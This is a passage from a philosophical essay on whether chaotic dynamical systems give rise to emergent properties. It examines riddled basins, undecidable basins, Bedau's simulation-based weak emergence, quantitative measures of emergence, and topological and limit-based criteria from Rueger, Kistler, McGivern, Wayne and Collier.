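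This improves on steps 2 and 3 because it concerns the basin as well as the later path, and it covers every starting point, including those right beside an attractor. It also distinguishes chaotic systems from steel rods. An observer can find out whether a rod is longer than a metre by measuring it precisely enough, unless it is exactly a metre long, but no measurement of finite precision at the particle's starting point can show where it will end up.

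Sommerer and Ott argued in 1996 that the outcome is uncomputable. Suppose a computer program can read as many digits of the starting state as it needs, but must answer "left" or "right" after reading finitely many. It must give the same answer for every start that shares those digits. Since the basins are intermingled, some of these starts go left and others go right, and both groups have positive volume. So a randomly chosen start has some chance of being misclassified. In 2003 the philosopher Matthew Parker made the claim precise and added that programs can often approximate riddled sets, making the total volume of misclassified starts as small as anyone wants, though never zero.

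Intermingled basins still have finite definitions, which is a problem for Newman. The formula for V, the equation of motion, six constants and the general definition of a basin specify the right-hand basin in a few lines. Because the basins are riddled, nobody can find out for certain whether a given particle is in the right-hand one. But if somebody did find out that a particle was there, she would also know that its state belonged to the set those lines define. The higher-level property of being in the basin is therefore the same as the finitely definable property of belonging to that set.

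Riddled basins are also much rarer than chaos. They normally require the system to have a surface that trajectories on it never leave, like the line y = 0 in Sommerer's example, and such surfaces usually come from an exact symmetry. *Riddled Basins and Unstable Dimension Variability in Chaotic Systems* (2001) compares a symmetric system with a non-symmetric one, and reports that in the non-symmetric system a riddled basin occurred only at a single critical point, beyond which the attractor stopped being one. In Sommerer's own system, raising p from 0.098 to 0.1 is enough to make the average sideways push overcome the pull, which turns the two attractors into repellers. The particle then spends long periods very close to the line, interrupted by sudden bursts of sideways motion.

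Riddling also occurs in physical systems. Ott and Sommerer predicted that it would appear when engineers coupled identical chaotic oscillators, because the states in which the oscillators move in step form the right kind of surface. James Heagy, Thomas Carroll and Louis Pecora of the US Naval Research Laboratory then demonstrated riddled basins in an electronic circuit. But noise creates a further difficulty for physical examples, because small random disturbances keep the particle from settling exactly onto an attractor. There are always starting points nearby that lead to the other attractor, so sooner or later a disturbance will put the particle on one of them and it will switch valleys. A real system may therefore never settle on either attractor, in which case there is no final outcome for its starting state to determine.

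### Basins that no algorithm can decide

An archangel who knows the exact starting state can predict which attractor a system with riddled basins will approach much better than a human observer can. Moore (1990), in *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems*, describes systems whose long-term behaviour no general method can predict, even from an exactly known starting state.

Moore begins with an ordinary chaotic system, the horseshoe map, which stretches and folds a region of a plane. Each point that stays in the region forever corresponds to an endless row of 0s and 1s, running in both directions from a central marker. One step of the map moves the whole row one place past the marker. An observer who knows only some of the digits soon runs out of them, so the system is unpredictable in practice. But someone who knows the whole row can predict the state a million steps ahead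 by looking a million places along. Moore therefore calls this system chaotic but not complex.

He then changes the rule so that each step also rewrites a few digits near the marker, and those digits determine which way the row moves. In one of his examples, with the point as the marker, the rule replaces 1.10 with 0.11 and moves the row one place to the left. The replacement turns the row …0001.1000… into …0000.1100…, and the move turns it back into …0001.1000…, so this state never changes. Other rows produce long, irregular patterns, with no obvious rule for calculating a later state without working through the steps in between.

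A Turing machine, an idealized computer with an unlimited tape, also works by reading, rewriting and moving. It can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every machine and every input, whether the machine will eventually halt. Moore represents halting as arrival in a particular region A of a dynamical system. For a suitable system of this kind, no algorithm can determine for every starting state whether the system will ever reach A, which means whether that state is in A's basin. Moore showed that a particle bouncing between a finite number of suitably shaped mirrors could carry out such a rule, as could a particle moving in a smooth three-dimensional potential. He admitted that his systems were "somewhat contrived", but thought it plausible that three bodies moving under gravity could be equally complex.

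In 1991 Newton da Costa and Francisco Doria proved a related result, that no general algorithm can decide from a system's equations whether the system is chaotic. Newman would presumably welcome both results, since they depend on mathematics and not on instruments.

But undecidable properties can be finitely definable. If Φ is Moore's rule, and Φⁿ(s) is the state after n steps from s, the basin of A is:

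B = {s : Φⁿ(s) is in A for some n}

A finite table specifies Φ, and a few digits specify A. Anyone who understands the formula knows what it means for a state to be in B, even though no algorithm can decide, for every state, whether it is in B. Newman's second clause is about defining a set, which is a different task from deciding its membership. So Moore's result shows that some basins are not computable, but it does not show that they meet the clause.

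Moore's result would not quite give Newman what he needs even if he dropped the demand about definitions. If a state is in Moore's basin, anyone who knows it exactly can confirm this by running the system until it reaches A. The observer can be left waiting forever only if the state never reaches A. The system reads only finitely many digits of the state before reaching A, so any other state that shares those digits will reach A too. For each state in the basin, finite precision is therefore enough to show that it is there, as it is in ordinary basins. The result also has little to do with strange attractors. Nearby trajectories in Moore's systems typically separate more slowly than exponentially, and reaching A need not involve a strange attractor.

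Newman could instead rewrite his second clause to say that a property is emergent if no algorithm can decide, from an exact description of a system's lower-level state, whether the system has it. The clause would then no longer depend on how precisely anyone can measure. It would exclude weight, shape and the length of rods to any chosen number of digits, and it would include Moore's basins.

It would also identify a real failure of derivation. For any consistent and reasonably powerful set of axioms that a computer could list, there are states that never reach A although nobody can prove this from the axioms. So a person who knew all the laws and the exact starting state might still be unable to derive the outcome. But arithmetic has the same limit. Some true statements about whole numbers can't be proved from any given set of such axioms, and nobody concludes that numbers have properties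 beyond their arithmetical ones. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports a parallel objection that Jessica Wilson published in 2013 against Mark Bedau, who defines weak emergence as derivability only by simulation. Wilson and other critics think that a definition based on what people cannot derive describes the limits of their knowledge, not the nature of the property.

The rewritten clause has another drawback for a philosopher of mind. Suppose that people with toothache reliably report it within a minute when asked, and that the laws governing their brains are computable. A program given a patient's exact physical state could simulate the question and the patient's response, so it would be an algorithm for deciding whether the patient had toothache. To the extent that a mental state can be reliably tested for in a limited time, then, it is not undecidable in the way that Moore's basins are.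 Newman would have to concentrate on mental states that nobody can reliably detect, which would usually exclude toothache.

### What an attractor explains

Under Newman's third clause, physics can place an occurrence of the property in a class even if nobody can identify it exactly. A result by Kevin Judd and Leonard Smith, mentioned in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, supports the part about indistinguishable members. They found that even with a perfect model and an infinite record of past observations, an observer cannot distinguish some trajectories from the system's actual one. The clause also needs some reason to think that the class is worth knowing. Newman hoped that his work would lead to an account of how scientists explain and understand things that they cannot reduce.

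Stephen Kellert had already offered such an account in *In the Wake of Chaos* (1993), which Newman cites. Kellert argued that chaos theory provides qualitative understanding. Scientists who use it predict what type of behaviour will occur, and at what point one type will give way to another, rather than exact values. They refer to geometrical mechanisms such as stretching and folding instead of tracing causes, and they look for patterns instead of laws. They also study the system as a whole, because its behaviour is not obvious from its equations and they often need a computer simulation to discover it.

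As a parameter rises, many systems switch from repeating one value to repeating two, then four, then eight, until they become chaotic. The gaps between the parameter values at successive switches shrink by a ratio that approaches about 4.669. The logistic map has this ratio, and measurements on fluids, lasers and chemical reactions give values close to it, though their mechanisms have little in common and don't resemble the map. A scientist who studied only the molecules of one fluid would have no reason to expect the agreement.

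But this case also counts against Kellert's emphasis on the qualitative, because 4.669 is a precise prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same objection to his treatment of the logistic map, much of whose behaviour mathematicians can predict exactly. His claim that deduction is largely irrelevant is also harder to defend now. One example supporting it was that nobody had proved sensitive dependence for the Lorenz equations, but Tucker has since proved it.

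The encyclopedia's more basic objection is that a strange attractor is an object in state space, so nothing with that shape exists in the fluid or pushes the molecules around. Finding the attractor may show that a system is chaotic, but it does not explain why the system became chaotic. Similarly, a temperature that rises every second day is good evidence of malaria, but the parasite causes the fever, not the shape of the temperature chart. To explain the chaos, a scientist would have to find the process that stretches and folds the trajectories, which will be different in a fluid than in a laser.

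Koperski argued in 2001 that attractors also add nothing to what a system can do. A trajectory on a strange attractor can pass only through points of state space that are, as he put it, "already there". The choice of variables determines which states are possible, and the equations determine how each state leads to the next, so identifying an attractor adds no new state or law. This objection applies to Newman if his emergent property is supposed to be something beyond the physics.

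A defender of Kellert could reply that we often explain things by showing what cannot happen. Once a trajectory is on a strange attractor, it can't settle into a regular cycle, and the encyclopedia suggests that the attractor's explanatory value may come from this kind of constraint. The reply is fair, because an attractor can explain why many different starts lead to similar behaviour. If a marble comes to rest at the bottom of a bowl wherever we release it, the shape of the bowl explains this better than a description of any one path, because it shows why the starting point made no difference.

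But the marble's attractor, the bottom of the bowl, is an ordinary one with a short definition, and physicists can derive both it and its basin from gravity, friction and the shape of the bowl. So an attractor can help scientists understand a system even if it is neither strange nor irreducible. Newman can keep Kellert's account of why it is useful to know which class of attractor a system has, but he can't use it as evidence for the second clause.

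## Emergence as behaviour that only simulation can derive

A few lines of mathematics can define the basin of a strange attractor, which is why Newman's second clause fails. But even with the definition, finding out what a particular system will do may take a lot of calculation. The philosopher Mark Bedau based a rival definition of emergence on the kind of calculation required.

In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) considers a system whose parts change according to a rule, which he calls the microdynamic. A macrostate is a feature of the whole that consists entirely in the states and arrangement of the parts. It is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the microdynamic and the system's external conditions, but only by simulation. The external conditions are just the starting state if the system is closed and deterministic, but otherwise they also include things such as chance events or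 material that enters and leaves.

To simulate a system is to apply its microdynamic one step at a time. The alternative, as Bedau explained in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* (2003), is a "short-cut" derivation, such as a formula that gives the state at any future time without calculating the states in between. For example, a ball dropped in a vacuum falls gt²/2 metres in t seconds.

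Broad's archangel could predict every macrostate of this kind by running a simulation, so none of them is emergent by Broad's test. Bedau accepts this, but denies that his own definition is about human limits. He imagines a "Laplacian supercalculator" that makes no mistakes and works many orders of magnitude faster than any person. It would finish sooner, but would still have to go through the same steps. If a genius discovered a short cut for some system, that would change only people's beliefs about which macrostates are weakly emergent, because on this view the existence of a short cut is a mathematical fact, like the existence of a proof.

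### The R pentomino

Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It takes place on an endless square grid where each cell is either alive or dead and has eight neighbours. At each step, a living cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. All the cells update at the same time.

Some patterns are easy to work out. A two-by-two block of living cells never changes, and a row of three, called a blinker, switches between horizontal and vertical. The five-cell glider recovers its shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. But the R pentomino, five cells in a shape like the letter R, expands irregularly, leaves debris and sends out gliders. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether its growth ever stops is to run the game. After 1,103 steps the pattern settles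 into blocks, blinkers and other simple remnants that fit into a region of 51 by 109 cells, apart from the gliders that have moved away. Bedau therefore counts the fact that its growth stops as weakly emergent.

He contrasts this with a game he calls Spreading Life, in which a dead cell comes alive if any neighbour is alive, and living cells never die. Anyone can see that the R pentomino grows forever there without running the game. Both games consist only of cells following a local rule, so the difference lies only in what it takes to derive the outcome.

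Bedau admits he has no proof that the R pentomino lacks a shortcut. Conway proved that Life patterns can act as a universal Turing machine, so no algorithm can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle down. As in Moore's systems, this rules out a general method, but a special argument might still work for any particular pattern. Bedau replies that a claim of weak emergence can have good empirical support without a proof. This is reasonable for a pattern that many people have studied, though the evidence is partly that nobody has found a shortcut.

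### Whether chaos is enough

Bedau describes sensitive dependence on initial conditions as a special source of weak emergence, but not the only one. He finds weak emergence throughout complex systems, whether or not they have the mechanisms that produce chaos. He also borrows a test from the *Scientific American* article by Crutchfield and colleagues, which is whether the effort of working out what a system will do is roughly proportional to how far ahead one looks.

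The logistic map with a multiplier of 4 is a good test of the link, because it is chaotic and has an exact solution. If the starting value is x₀ = sin²θ, the first step gives:

x₁ = 4 sin²θ (1 − sin²θ) = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ)

Each step doubles the angle, so after n steps:

xₙ = sin²(2ⁿθ)

Adding a half-turn to an angle does not change its sin², so we can measure the angle in half-turns, as φ = θ/π. For a starting value of 0.3, φ is about 0.184505. Eight doublings multiply it by 256, which gives 47.2333. The 47 whole half-turns can be discarded, and the sin² of the remaining 0.2333 half-turns is 0.4476. The map reaches the same value in eight separate steps.

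Anyone can therefore calculate step 1,000 directly, without the 999 values in between. But this requires a little over 1,000 binary digits of φ, because each doubling moves the digits one place to the left and the whole half-turns drop out. Each further step requires about one more digit.

The jump resembles a simulation by the effort test, because reading a thousand digits takes longer than reading a hundred, and calculating them from x₀ takes longer still. But it is a short cut by Bedau's definition, because it skips the intermediate states. It also takes much less computation than iterating the map. With fast arithmetic, the work of jumping to step n grows only a little faster than n. Iterating to the same accuracy takes n multiplications of numbers up to about n digits long, so the work grows roughly as n².

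The definition is the better guide here. The need for more digits comes from the question, since any method that predicts step 1,000 needs about 1,000 digits' worth of information at the start. For some starting values, even the effort test fails. If φ is 1/q for some whole number q, xₙ depends only on the remainder when 2ⁿ is divided by q. A computer can find that remainder for a trillion steps with only about 40 repeated squarings. Such trajectories are untypical because they eventually repeat, but nearby trajectories still separate from them exponentially.

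Bedau could object that the logistic map is a single number, with no parts and so no macrostates. But suppose a system consists of a thousand logistic maps that do not affect one another. Their average is a macrostate, and the formula gives it at any step:

average at step n = (1/1000) Σ sin²(2ⁿθᵢ)

The whole system is chaotic, and its average still has a short-cut derivation. So chaos does not suffice for weak emergence in Bedau's sense.

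Most chaotic systems, including the Lorenz equations, have no known formula of this kind, so the position of a Lorenz trajectory after a long time may well be weakly emergent. But if it is, the growth of errors can't be the whole reason, because errors grow just as surely in the solvable map. Weak emergence depends on whether the steps can be combined into a formula.

Newman's own property does not fit the definition very well either. Proving that almost every state of a system leads to its strange attractor does not usually require following each trajectory, and once that is proved, nobody needs a simulation to place a particular state in the basin. When basins have fractal boundaries, simulation may be the only way to discover which basin a state is in. But the same is true of the pendulum that stops over one of three magnets, and none of its attractors is strange.

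### Excluding random patterns

Bedau's definition is broad. He allows that a knife's ability to slice bread may be weakly emergent relative to its molecules, and this doesn't trouble him, because he thinks weak emergence is common and interesting cases of it are rare. Nora Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, thinks the definition is too broad. A random-looking scatter of living and dead cells may also be impossible to derive without simulation, but it has no pattern to explain. The philosopher Paul Humphreys had described an automaton that passes from one random state to another without producing order, and Bedau's definition could count its states as emergent.

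Berenstain therefore adds a condition. A weakly emergent macrostate must also be algorithmically compressible, meaning that it can be reconstructed exactly from a description shorter than a cell-by-cell list. She uses the example of a grid of 144 cells, 28 of them black. The full list takes 144 bits, one for each cell. Her figure of 29 bits for naming only the black cells is wrong, because it takes more than seven bits to pick out one cell from 144, so a simple list of 28 would be longer than the full list. The grid is still compressible, because one can number all the grids that have exactly 28 black cells and give the number of this one, which takes about 99 bits, plus eight more to state how many cells are black.

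The condition is meant to exclude only completely random macrostates, so any compression is enough to meet it. Some chaotic behaviour still fails. If an observer records only whether the logistic map is in the left or right half of its range, almost every starting value produces a record with the statistics of a fair coin, and no program much shorter than the record can print it.

But the condition doesn't separate orderly states from messy ones as neatly as Berenstain hoped. She measures compressibility by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a state, however long the program takes to run. The debris of the R pentomino after 500 steps may look patternless, but a short program can produce it by starting with the five cells and applying the rule 500 times. The same is true of any state that a simple rule produces from a simple start in an easily specified number of steps.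 So the condition mainly excludes states that inherit randomness from their starting conditions. To exclude all disorder, it would need a measure of pattern that doesn't count the simulation itself as a description.

### Whether the need to simulate is only about knowledge

Wilson objects that such a definition only describes the limits of people's knowledge. Berenstain replies that some of these limits have causes outside the knower. She infers that a limit reflects a feature of the world when mathematicians prove that no possible observer could overcome it, as they have for some problems about computation.

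Bedau (2008), in *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?*, answers that weak emergence involves a complex pattern in nature's own network of small-scale causes. He says that a simulation follows this network, or "crawls the causal web". In a note, he counts Newman among the writers who accept that emergence is just in the mind and see this as an advantage, because such emergence certainly exists and has no objectionable metaphysics. This fits Newman's phrase "epistemically impossible", although Newman used ideal theories to try to make emergence independent of what people happen to know.

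In his 2003 paper, Bedau had already conceded part of the objection. If a jumble of cells in the Game of Life happens to emit six evenly spaced gliders, the only explanation is the history of all the individual cells, and Bedau agrees that any autonomy here is "merely epistemological". A glider gun, by contrast, is a pattern that emits gliders at regular intervals, so it would have produced more even if something had destroyed the first six. Many different arrangements of cells are glider guns, and the presence of one explains the stream in a way that the cell-by-cell history does not.

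Bedau gives a similar account of a traffic jam during a transit strike. The histories of the individual cars explain why everybody was late, but they leave out that so much traffic would have made people late whichever cars were on the road. He calls such cases robust and concludes that their autonomy is a matter of what exists.

This shows that large-scale patterns are real and useful in explanation, but the need for simulation contributes little to the argument. Spreading Life is equally robust, because any starting pattern with at least one living cell eventually covers any region of the grid, however large. Yet this behaviour has a short-cut derivation, so Bedau does not count it as emergent. The gas law is also robust, since it holds for countless arrangements of molecules, and physicists derive it with a page of algebra. Bedau notes that he could recast his argument in terms of multiple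 realization, as Fodor did for the special sciences, and that version would not involve simulation.

Both sides can therefore be partly right. Bedau's weak emergence is objective, because whether a shortcut exists does not depend on anyone's abilities. But he also holds that weakly emergent phenomena are nothing more than the small-scale phenomena that make them up. The length of a calculation can be an objective fact without giving the system any property beyond those the calculation describes.

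### Measuring emergence in chaotic systems

Other researchers have tried to make emergence a quantity. Their measures rest on different ideas, but several give chaotic motion a low score.

Barnett and Seth (2021), in *Dynamical independence*, took their inspiration from Bedau. They call a large-scale variable dynamically independent if knowing the small-scale details would not improve a prediction based on the variable's own past. The total momentum of an isolated galaxy is an example, since it stays the same whatever the individual stars do. To measure departures from independence, they calculate how much extra information the details supply:

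T = H(Yₜ | past of Y) − H(Yₜ | past of Y and X)

Here Y is the large-scale variable, X is the detailed state, and H is the uncertainty that remains about Y at time t. For deterministic systems with continuous states, such as the Lorenz equations, the measure fails when Y is also continuous, because the quantities involved become infinite. Barnett and Seth suggest either adding a little noise and studying what happens as the noise shrinks, or asking whether Y follows an equation of its own.

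The calculation does work for the left-or-right record of the logistic map. The record's past entries give no information about the next one, so the first term is one bit. The exact state determines the next entry, so the second term is zero. T is therefore one bit, the largest value possible for a variable with two values, which means the record is as far as it could be from evolving independently of the underlying state.

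Causal emergence is defined in terms of effective information, which measures how much a system's next state would reveal about which state it was put into, if each state were chosen with equal probability. A system shows causal emergence if a coarser description of it has more effective information than a finer one. The result depends on how the investigator groups the states. For a small network of on–off units, *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) gives effective information of 1.55 for one grouping and 0.18 for another, and only the first shows causal emergence.

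With the tent map, the rescaled form of the logistic map, coarsening in the obvious way always loses information. If an investigator divides its range into N equal cells, where N is a power of two, one step stretches each cell over exactly two others. The effective information is then:

EI = log₂N − 1

The score is two bits with eight cells, one with four and zero with two, so these coarser descriptions show no causal emergence. Each score is one bit below the maximum for that number of cells. The map is deterministic, but grouping its states loses one bit because the present cell does not determine which of two cells comes next.

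Mathematicians have a separate notion, metric emergence, which is roughly the number of different long-run averages needed to describe nearly all of a system's trajectories. *Emergence in dynamical systems* (2026) considers a map that doubles an angle at each step, as the exact solution of the logistic map does. The map's entropy, the rate at which it produces new information, is log 2 per step. Its metric emergence is still 1, the lowest possible value, because almost every trajectory has the same long-run averages. Another map has zero entropy and the highest possible order of a related quantity, local emergence. How chaotic a system is therefore does not determine how emergent it is in this sense.

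In *Quantifying Emergence in Terms of Persistent Mutual Information* (2010), Ball, Diakonova and MacKay measured how much information a system's past gives about its distant future. They call a feature strongly emergent if nobody could forecast it without knowing the history of that particular system. This sense of "strong" is compatible with physicalism. They let the logistic map settle for at least 100,000 steps and then compared states 100,000 steps apart, repeating this for many values of the multiplier.

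When the map repeats every T steps, the score is log T, because anyone who knows the system's current place in its cycle can predict its later places. At a multiplier of 4, an observer with limited precision gets a score of zero. Between these extremes, the map can visit a set of bands in a fixed order while moving chaotically within each one. The score is then at least the logarithm of the number of bands. As the multiplier rises towards about 3.68, sixteen bands merge into eight, then four, then two, and the score falls. In these cases the score reflects the regular order of the bands and not the chaos inside them.

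The measure does give basins a role. If a share pᵢ of the starting states leads to the i-th of several separate long-term outcomes, the score over unlimited time is:

I(∞) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Two basins of equal size therefore give a score of log 2, or one bit, if the motion within each retains no other information about its past. Two strange attractors with thoroughly mixing motion would give this score, and so would two positions of rest.

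## Emergence as qualitatively new behaviour

A layer of fluid heated gently from below conducts the heat upwards without moving. If the heating increases past a certain point, the fluid starts to circulate. The philosopher Alexander Rueger based an account of emergence on changes of this kind and developed it further with Patrick McGivern. The strength of the heating is a control parameter, a quantity that stays fixed during one run of a system but can differ between runs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of the account, new behaviour emerges when a comparatively small change in a control parameter makes a system behave in a qualitatively different way.

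Rueger (2000), in *Robust Supervenience and Emergence*, wanted a kind of emergence that physicalists could accept, so he kept supervenience but added a requirement of robustness, taken from dynamical systems theory. A system is structurally stable if sufficiently small changes in its rule leave the overall pattern of its trajectories unchanged. Similarly, a higher-level property is robust if small changes at the lower level leave it qualitatively the same. Emergence occurs where this stability is lost. It requires no extra laws, so it is a form of weak emergence.

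### When two patterns of motion differ

Kistler explains how topology can make "qualitatively different" precise. Two spaces are topologically equivalent if one can be stretched into the other without cutting it or merging separate parts. For two maps f and g, the condition is that some continuous, reversible matching h between their states satisfies:

h(f(x)) = g(h(x))

In words, taking a step under f and then translating the result gives the same state as translating first and then taking a step under g. For systems that change continuously, the matching must carry trajectories onto trajectories and preserve their direction. The logistic map with a multiplier of 4 is equivalent to the tent map in this sense, because the rescaling that turns one into the other is such a matching.

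Equivalent maps have cycles of the same lengths. If f returns to x after two steps, g returns to h(x) after two steps. So if only one of two maps has a cycle of length two, they are qualitatively different.

The logistic map shows how such differences arise. With a multiplier r, its rule is:

x′ = rx(1 − x)

Biologists use the logistic map, x → rx(1 − x), as a simple model of a population that changes from one generation to the next, where x is the population as a share of the maximum. When r is between 1 and 3, the population settles at x = 1 − 1/r, the value that the map leaves unchanged. Each step multiplies a small displacement from this value by the map's slope there, which is 2 − r. At r = 2.9 the factor is −0.9, so the displacement changes sign at each step and shrinks towards zero. At r = 3.1 the factor is −1.1, so the displacement grows.

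Above 3, the population therefore alternates between two values. At r = 3.2 they are about 0.513 and 0.799. Going once round this cycle multiplies a small displacement by 4 + 2r − r², which reaches −1 when r = 1 + √6, or about 3.449. The cycle of two then becomes unstable and a cycle of four replaces it. At r = 3.5 the values are about 0.383, 0.827, 0.501 and 0.875. Further doublings follow at ever shorter intervals:

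| Length of cycle | Starts at r | Gap before next doubling | Gap divided by next gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3.00000 | 0.44949 | 4.751 |
| 4 | 3.44949 | 0.09460 | 4.656 |
| 8 | 3.54409 | 0.02032 | 4.668 |
| 16 | 3.56441 | 0.00435 | |

The doublings accumulate at about r = 3.570, and chaos first appears just beyond that value. By Rueger's test, alternation is new at r = 3 and the cycle of four is new at r = 3.449, even though the rule has the same form throughout.

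But the topological test also detects a change at r = 2, where the factor 2 − r changes sign. Below 2, the population approaches its final value from one side, and above 2 it overshoots and approaches from alternating sides. No continuous matching can turn one kind of approach into the other. Yet the population settles at a single value in both cases, and few people would call the overshooting emergent.

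Chaos causes more trouble for the test. Beyond 3.570, the map has "windows" of r in which regular cycles return, such as a cycle of three at about 3.828. In the 1990s mathematicians proved that every range of r, however narrow, contains such windows, so the logistic map is not structurally stable at any chaotic value of r. Tucker proved that the Lorenz attractor does persist when the parameters change slightly. But John Guckenheimer and Robert Williams had shown in the 1970s, for a geometrical model of that attractor, that neighbouring versions are generally not topologically equivalent. If every topological difference counted, a new property would emerge at almost every adjustment of the heating. Rueger can avoid this by comparing broader types of behaviour, such as "steady", "periodic" and "chaotic", but then he needs a criterion other than topological equivalence for what counts as new.

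Kistler thinks the topological test is too strict. His example is a gas that obeys the van der Waals equation, which accounts for the size of the molecules and the attraction between them. Above a critical temperature, the gas expands steadily as the pressure falls, and no pressure can liquefy it. Below that temperature, the curve of pressure against volume has a bump and the gas can condense. This difference is qualitative, but a curve with a bump can be stretched into one without, so the test does not count it. Kistler therefore allows "other mathematical criteria", without listing them. Rueger could answer by considering the possible states of the gas instead of the shape of the curve. Each pressure allows one steady volume above the critical temperature, but some pressures allow three below it, and topologically equivalent systems must have the same number of steady states.

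Kistler also disagrees with Rueger's view that the gaseous state emerges over time from the liquid state. Kistler treats the sudden change as evidence that a property of the whole differs in kind from the properties its molecules have at the same moment. His version is more useful in the philosophy of mind, where the question is how a pain relates to the brain activity that accompanies it, rather than to earlier activity.

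### Universality

The ratio in the last column of the table approaches 4.669, which is called Feigenbaum's constant after the physicist Mitchell Feigenbaum. Measurements on very different systems also come close to this value. Albert Libchaber and his colleagues, for instance, obtained about 4.4 from the first few doublings in a convecting layer of mercury. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such universality to multiple realizability and notes that many writers regard it as a case of emergence.

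Feigenbaum also explained why the constant recurs. The graph of the logistic map is a single hump. Applying the map twice and magnifying the new graph near the peak gives roughly the original hump turned upside down. Repeating this procedure at the value of r where the doublings accumulate brings every smooth hump with a peak shaped like x² towards the same shape. The constant measures how quickly a slight change in r drives the map away from that shape. Oscar Lanford completed a computer-assisted proof of the main steps in 1982. A flatter peak, shaped like x⁴, gives a different constant, about 7.28.

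Universality therefore supports one kind of autonomy. A physicist can predict the spacing of the doublings without knowing what a fluid is made of, as long as a map with the right sort of hump describes the fluid's behaviour. Universality is also a good answer to Fodor's puzzle about why different mechanisms produce the same regularity. But reductionists can accept this answer too, because it derives the regularity from a feature that the mechanisms share.

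### Reduction as a limit

McGivern and Rueger (2010), in *Hierarchies and Levels of Reality*, define a large-scale theory as reducible to a small-scale one if the small-scale solutions converge uniformly to the large-scale solutions as the ratio of the scales goes to zero. Convergence is uniform if the largest difference between the solutions at any point also goes to zero.

Their example is a rod whose ends are at fixed temperatures. On a small scale, the rod consists of atoms in a regular row, and its conductivity k is high near each atom and low in between. The steady temperature T satisfies:

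d/dx [k dT/dx] = 0

McGivern and Rueger say that the small-scale temperature does not generally converge uniformly to the large-scale one, and conclude that the reduction fails. A simple case suggests otherwise. Suppose the rod consists of identical cells of length P, each with conductivity 1 in one half and 3 in the other. If the heat flow is q, the temperature falls at a rate of q in the poor conductor and q/3 in the good one. The average is 2q/3, so the rod as a whole has a conductivity of 1.5. The temperature never differs from a straight line by more than qP/6. With a hundred cells, this maximum difference is 0.25% of the total fall, and it goes to zero as the cells shrink.

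The temperature therefore does converge uniformly, and by their own definition the reduction succeeds. The gradient doesn't converge, because it keeps jumping between q and q/3 however small the cells are. So on this definition the reduction can succeed or fail for the same rod, depending on which quantity one compares.

In other systems the limit really is singular, meaning that what happens at the limit differs from what happens on the way to it. Wayne (2010), in *Emergence and Singular Limits*, argues that even this does not show a failure of explanation. He uses the van der Pol oscillator, which had been one of Rueger's own examples:

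d²x/dt² − ε(1 − x²) dx/dt + x = 0

The middle term adds energy when x is small and removes it when x is large. If ε is zero, the oscillator swings forever with whatever amplitude it had at the start. If ε is even slightly above zero, almost every start leads eventually to an amplitude of about 2. Setting ε to zero therefore loses the long-run behaviour completely. But for small ε, averaging over each swing gives an equation for the amplitude A:

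dA/dt = (ε/2) A(1 − A²/4)

The amplitude grows when it is below 2 and shrinks when it is above 2. This explanation uses only the oscillator's own equation, so Wayne is right that a singular limit alone does not show that something is irreducible.

### Collier's stricter conditions

John Collier wanted emergence in Broad's stronger sense, in which the behaviour of the whole is irreducible and unpredictable even in principle. He looked for physical conditions that would guarantee this and that scientists could test. Collier (2013), in *Emergence in Dynamical Systems*, proposes five:

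1. The system is subject to a non-holonomic constraint.
2. Energy or information enters and leaves the system, so its boundary conditions can change.
3. The system has more than one attractor.
4. At least one of its properties changes at about the same rate as the constraint.
5. That property is essential to the system.

A constraint is holonomic if one can write it as an equation between positions, possibly involving time. The rod of a pendulum of length L, for example, imposes the constraint x² + y² = L². A non-holonomic constraint involves rates of change that cannot be eliminated in this way. An upright wheel that rolls without slipping cannot move sideways. If θ is the direction in which it points, then:

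(dx/dt) sin θ = (dy/dt) cos θ

But by rolling and turning, the wheel can reach any position and face in any direction, so no equation relating positions alone expresses the constraint. Collier also counts systems that dissipate energy as non-holonomic. He argues that we cannot separate the laws of such systems from their boundary conditions, and therefore cannot calculate their behaviour from the interactions of their parts.

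Chaos is not enough to meet these conditions. Collier says that the Lorenz system fails the third because it has a single attractor, which it will predictably reach. He adds that without the fifth there may be "just a chaotic system". Sommerer's particle, with its two strange attractors, would at least meet the third condition. Collier's preferred examples are not chaotic in their final states. Mercury, for example, rotates three times for every two orbits of the Sun, but tidal friction could have brought it to a different ratio. Each ratio has its own basin, and Collier thinks the boundaries between them are almost certainly fractal.

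His argument that such outcomes are unpredictable in principle is weak, however. As with other ordinary basins, we can predict the outcome from any state off the boundary if we measure that state precisely enough. Dissipation and non-holonomic constraints are also distinct in standard mechanics. An ideal rolling wheel has a non-holonomic constraint but loses no energy. A pendulum with friction loses energy under a holonomic constraint, and its motion is predictable.

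Collier's other main example is the circulating fluid. He says there is no known way to derive the circulation from the motions of the molecules or from local fluid dynamics. But in 1916 Lord Rayleigh started from the equations for a motionless layer of fluid and calculated how much heating would make small disturbances grow into circulation. Dennis Rapaport later simulated a fluid molecule by molecule, and convection rolls appeared. The rolls may be weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, but they follow from what the parts do.

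Collier admits that a synchronized planet is not "radically novel like life or mind". In 2016, Paul Humphreys described a more drastic change, which he called transformational emergence. It occurs when something fundamental becomes a different kind of thing that has at least one new property and obeys different laws. His main example is the muon, a particle with no parts, which quickly decays into an electron and two kinds of neutrino. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that this stretches the traditional concept, since it no longer involves a whole and its parts. Nothing comparable happens when a system becomes chaotic. The drops from a chaotic tap are still water and obey the same laws as those from a tap that drips regularly.

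### Contextual emergence and quantum mechanics

Robert Bishop, Michael Silberstein and Mark Pexton argue instead, in *Emergence in Context* (2022), that the lower level supplies some of the necessary conditions for a higher-level property, but not sufficient ones, and that the context supplies the rest. For example, the laws that govern individual molecules do not by themselves give a gas a temperature. The usual derivation also requires the gas to be in or near thermal equilibrium, which is a condition on the gas as a whole. This is the reverse of multiple realizability, where each lower-level state is sufficient for the higher-level property but none is necessary.

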